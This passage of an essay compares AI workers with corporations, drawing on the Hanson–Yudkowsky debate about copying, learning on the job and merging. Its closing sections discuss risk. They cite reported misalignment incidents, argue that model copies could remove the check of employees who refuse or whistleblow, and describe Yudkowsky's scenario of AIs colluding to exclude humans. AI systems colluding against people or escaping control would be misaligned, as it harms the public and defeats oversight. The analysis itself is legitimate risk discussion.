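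The calculation, which counts workers and scores a good human handler as 1, leaves out Yudkowsky's main argument. He complained that Hanson's scenarios contained cheap human-like workers whose minds nobody redesigned. He pointed out that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, and that ten thousand researchers can't do in a year what a hundred can do in a century. If developers build minds much better than ours, a job's value may rise far above 1, and copying will multiply that higher value too.

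### What happens to the corporate precedent

How well Grace's comparison of AI with corporations holds up depends on which row of the table AI is in.

A firm staffed by copies of a fixed model, which does not learn from its work, would resemble a franchise chain that could open any number of branches overnight. It could be very large, but its branches would lack local knowledge, and a human rival that keeps its staff would do better work in its older offices, where employees have learned from experience. Corporations remain a fairly good guide to such a firm. If the copies shared notes, the firm would be something like a government department, except that every clerk would have read all the files.

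Learning in the weights is a bigger departure from how human organizations work, even without merging. If a firm's hundred offices learned separately, it would have a hundred versions of its staff and could copy the best one for every similar town. It would then have the replication that Gwern Branwen found missing in human companies, as well as the variation that identical copies lack. It would still have trouble moving lessons between very different offices, as any large company does.

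With good merging, every worker would know what every other worker had learned. No corporation or state has come close to this, so we could learn little from their record about what such an organization could do. Grace asked for a premise that is true of AI and not of corporations, and this is one. But it holds only if r stays high with hundreds of contributors, which no experiment has yet shown for separate bodies of facts.

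### More capable and more dangerous

Corporations are a reassuring precedent because their abilities are limited and people can still control them. The calculation is only about ability, and a weaker precedent is not in itself evidence of danger. A copy worth 1.00 settles flood claims better than one worth 0.60, but whether it would ever do harm depends on what it is trying to do, what it has access to and who can switch it off.

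AI can also cause harm without learning on the job. Last Week in AI reports that OpenAI disclosed nine misalignment incidents in September 2026, when no leading public model appeared to change its weights during use. Continual learning would add another problem, because much AI safety research assumes that a model's weights stay fixed, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes.

AI that learns on the job could remove one of the ordinary checks on corporations, even if it never wanted anything for itself. An insurer that wanted to cheat its customers would need many handlers to go along with it, and some would refuse, resign or call a newspaper. Copies of one model might all refuse or all go along. As long as copies stay at 0.60, the insurer still needs people for the rest of the work, and those people can object, but if copies reach 1.00, it can do without them.

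Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether other checks would work. Hanson expected AIs to need property rights and courts to keep the peace among themselves, so they would not want to undermine those institutions by killing or robbing people. He also wanted developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their systems caused, and he thought pit bull owners should do the same. Yudkowsky answered that AIs without humane values could easily agree to exclude people.

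Hanson's protection depends on many AIs having separate interests. Copies that constantly merge what they learn might have fewer disputes for a court to settle, and so less reason to keep the courts. They could still have different owners, though, and rival insurers would keep suing each other. Gradual progress wouldn't settle the matter either. Yudkowsky said his argument would be just as strong if the AI's rise took two years instead of a week.
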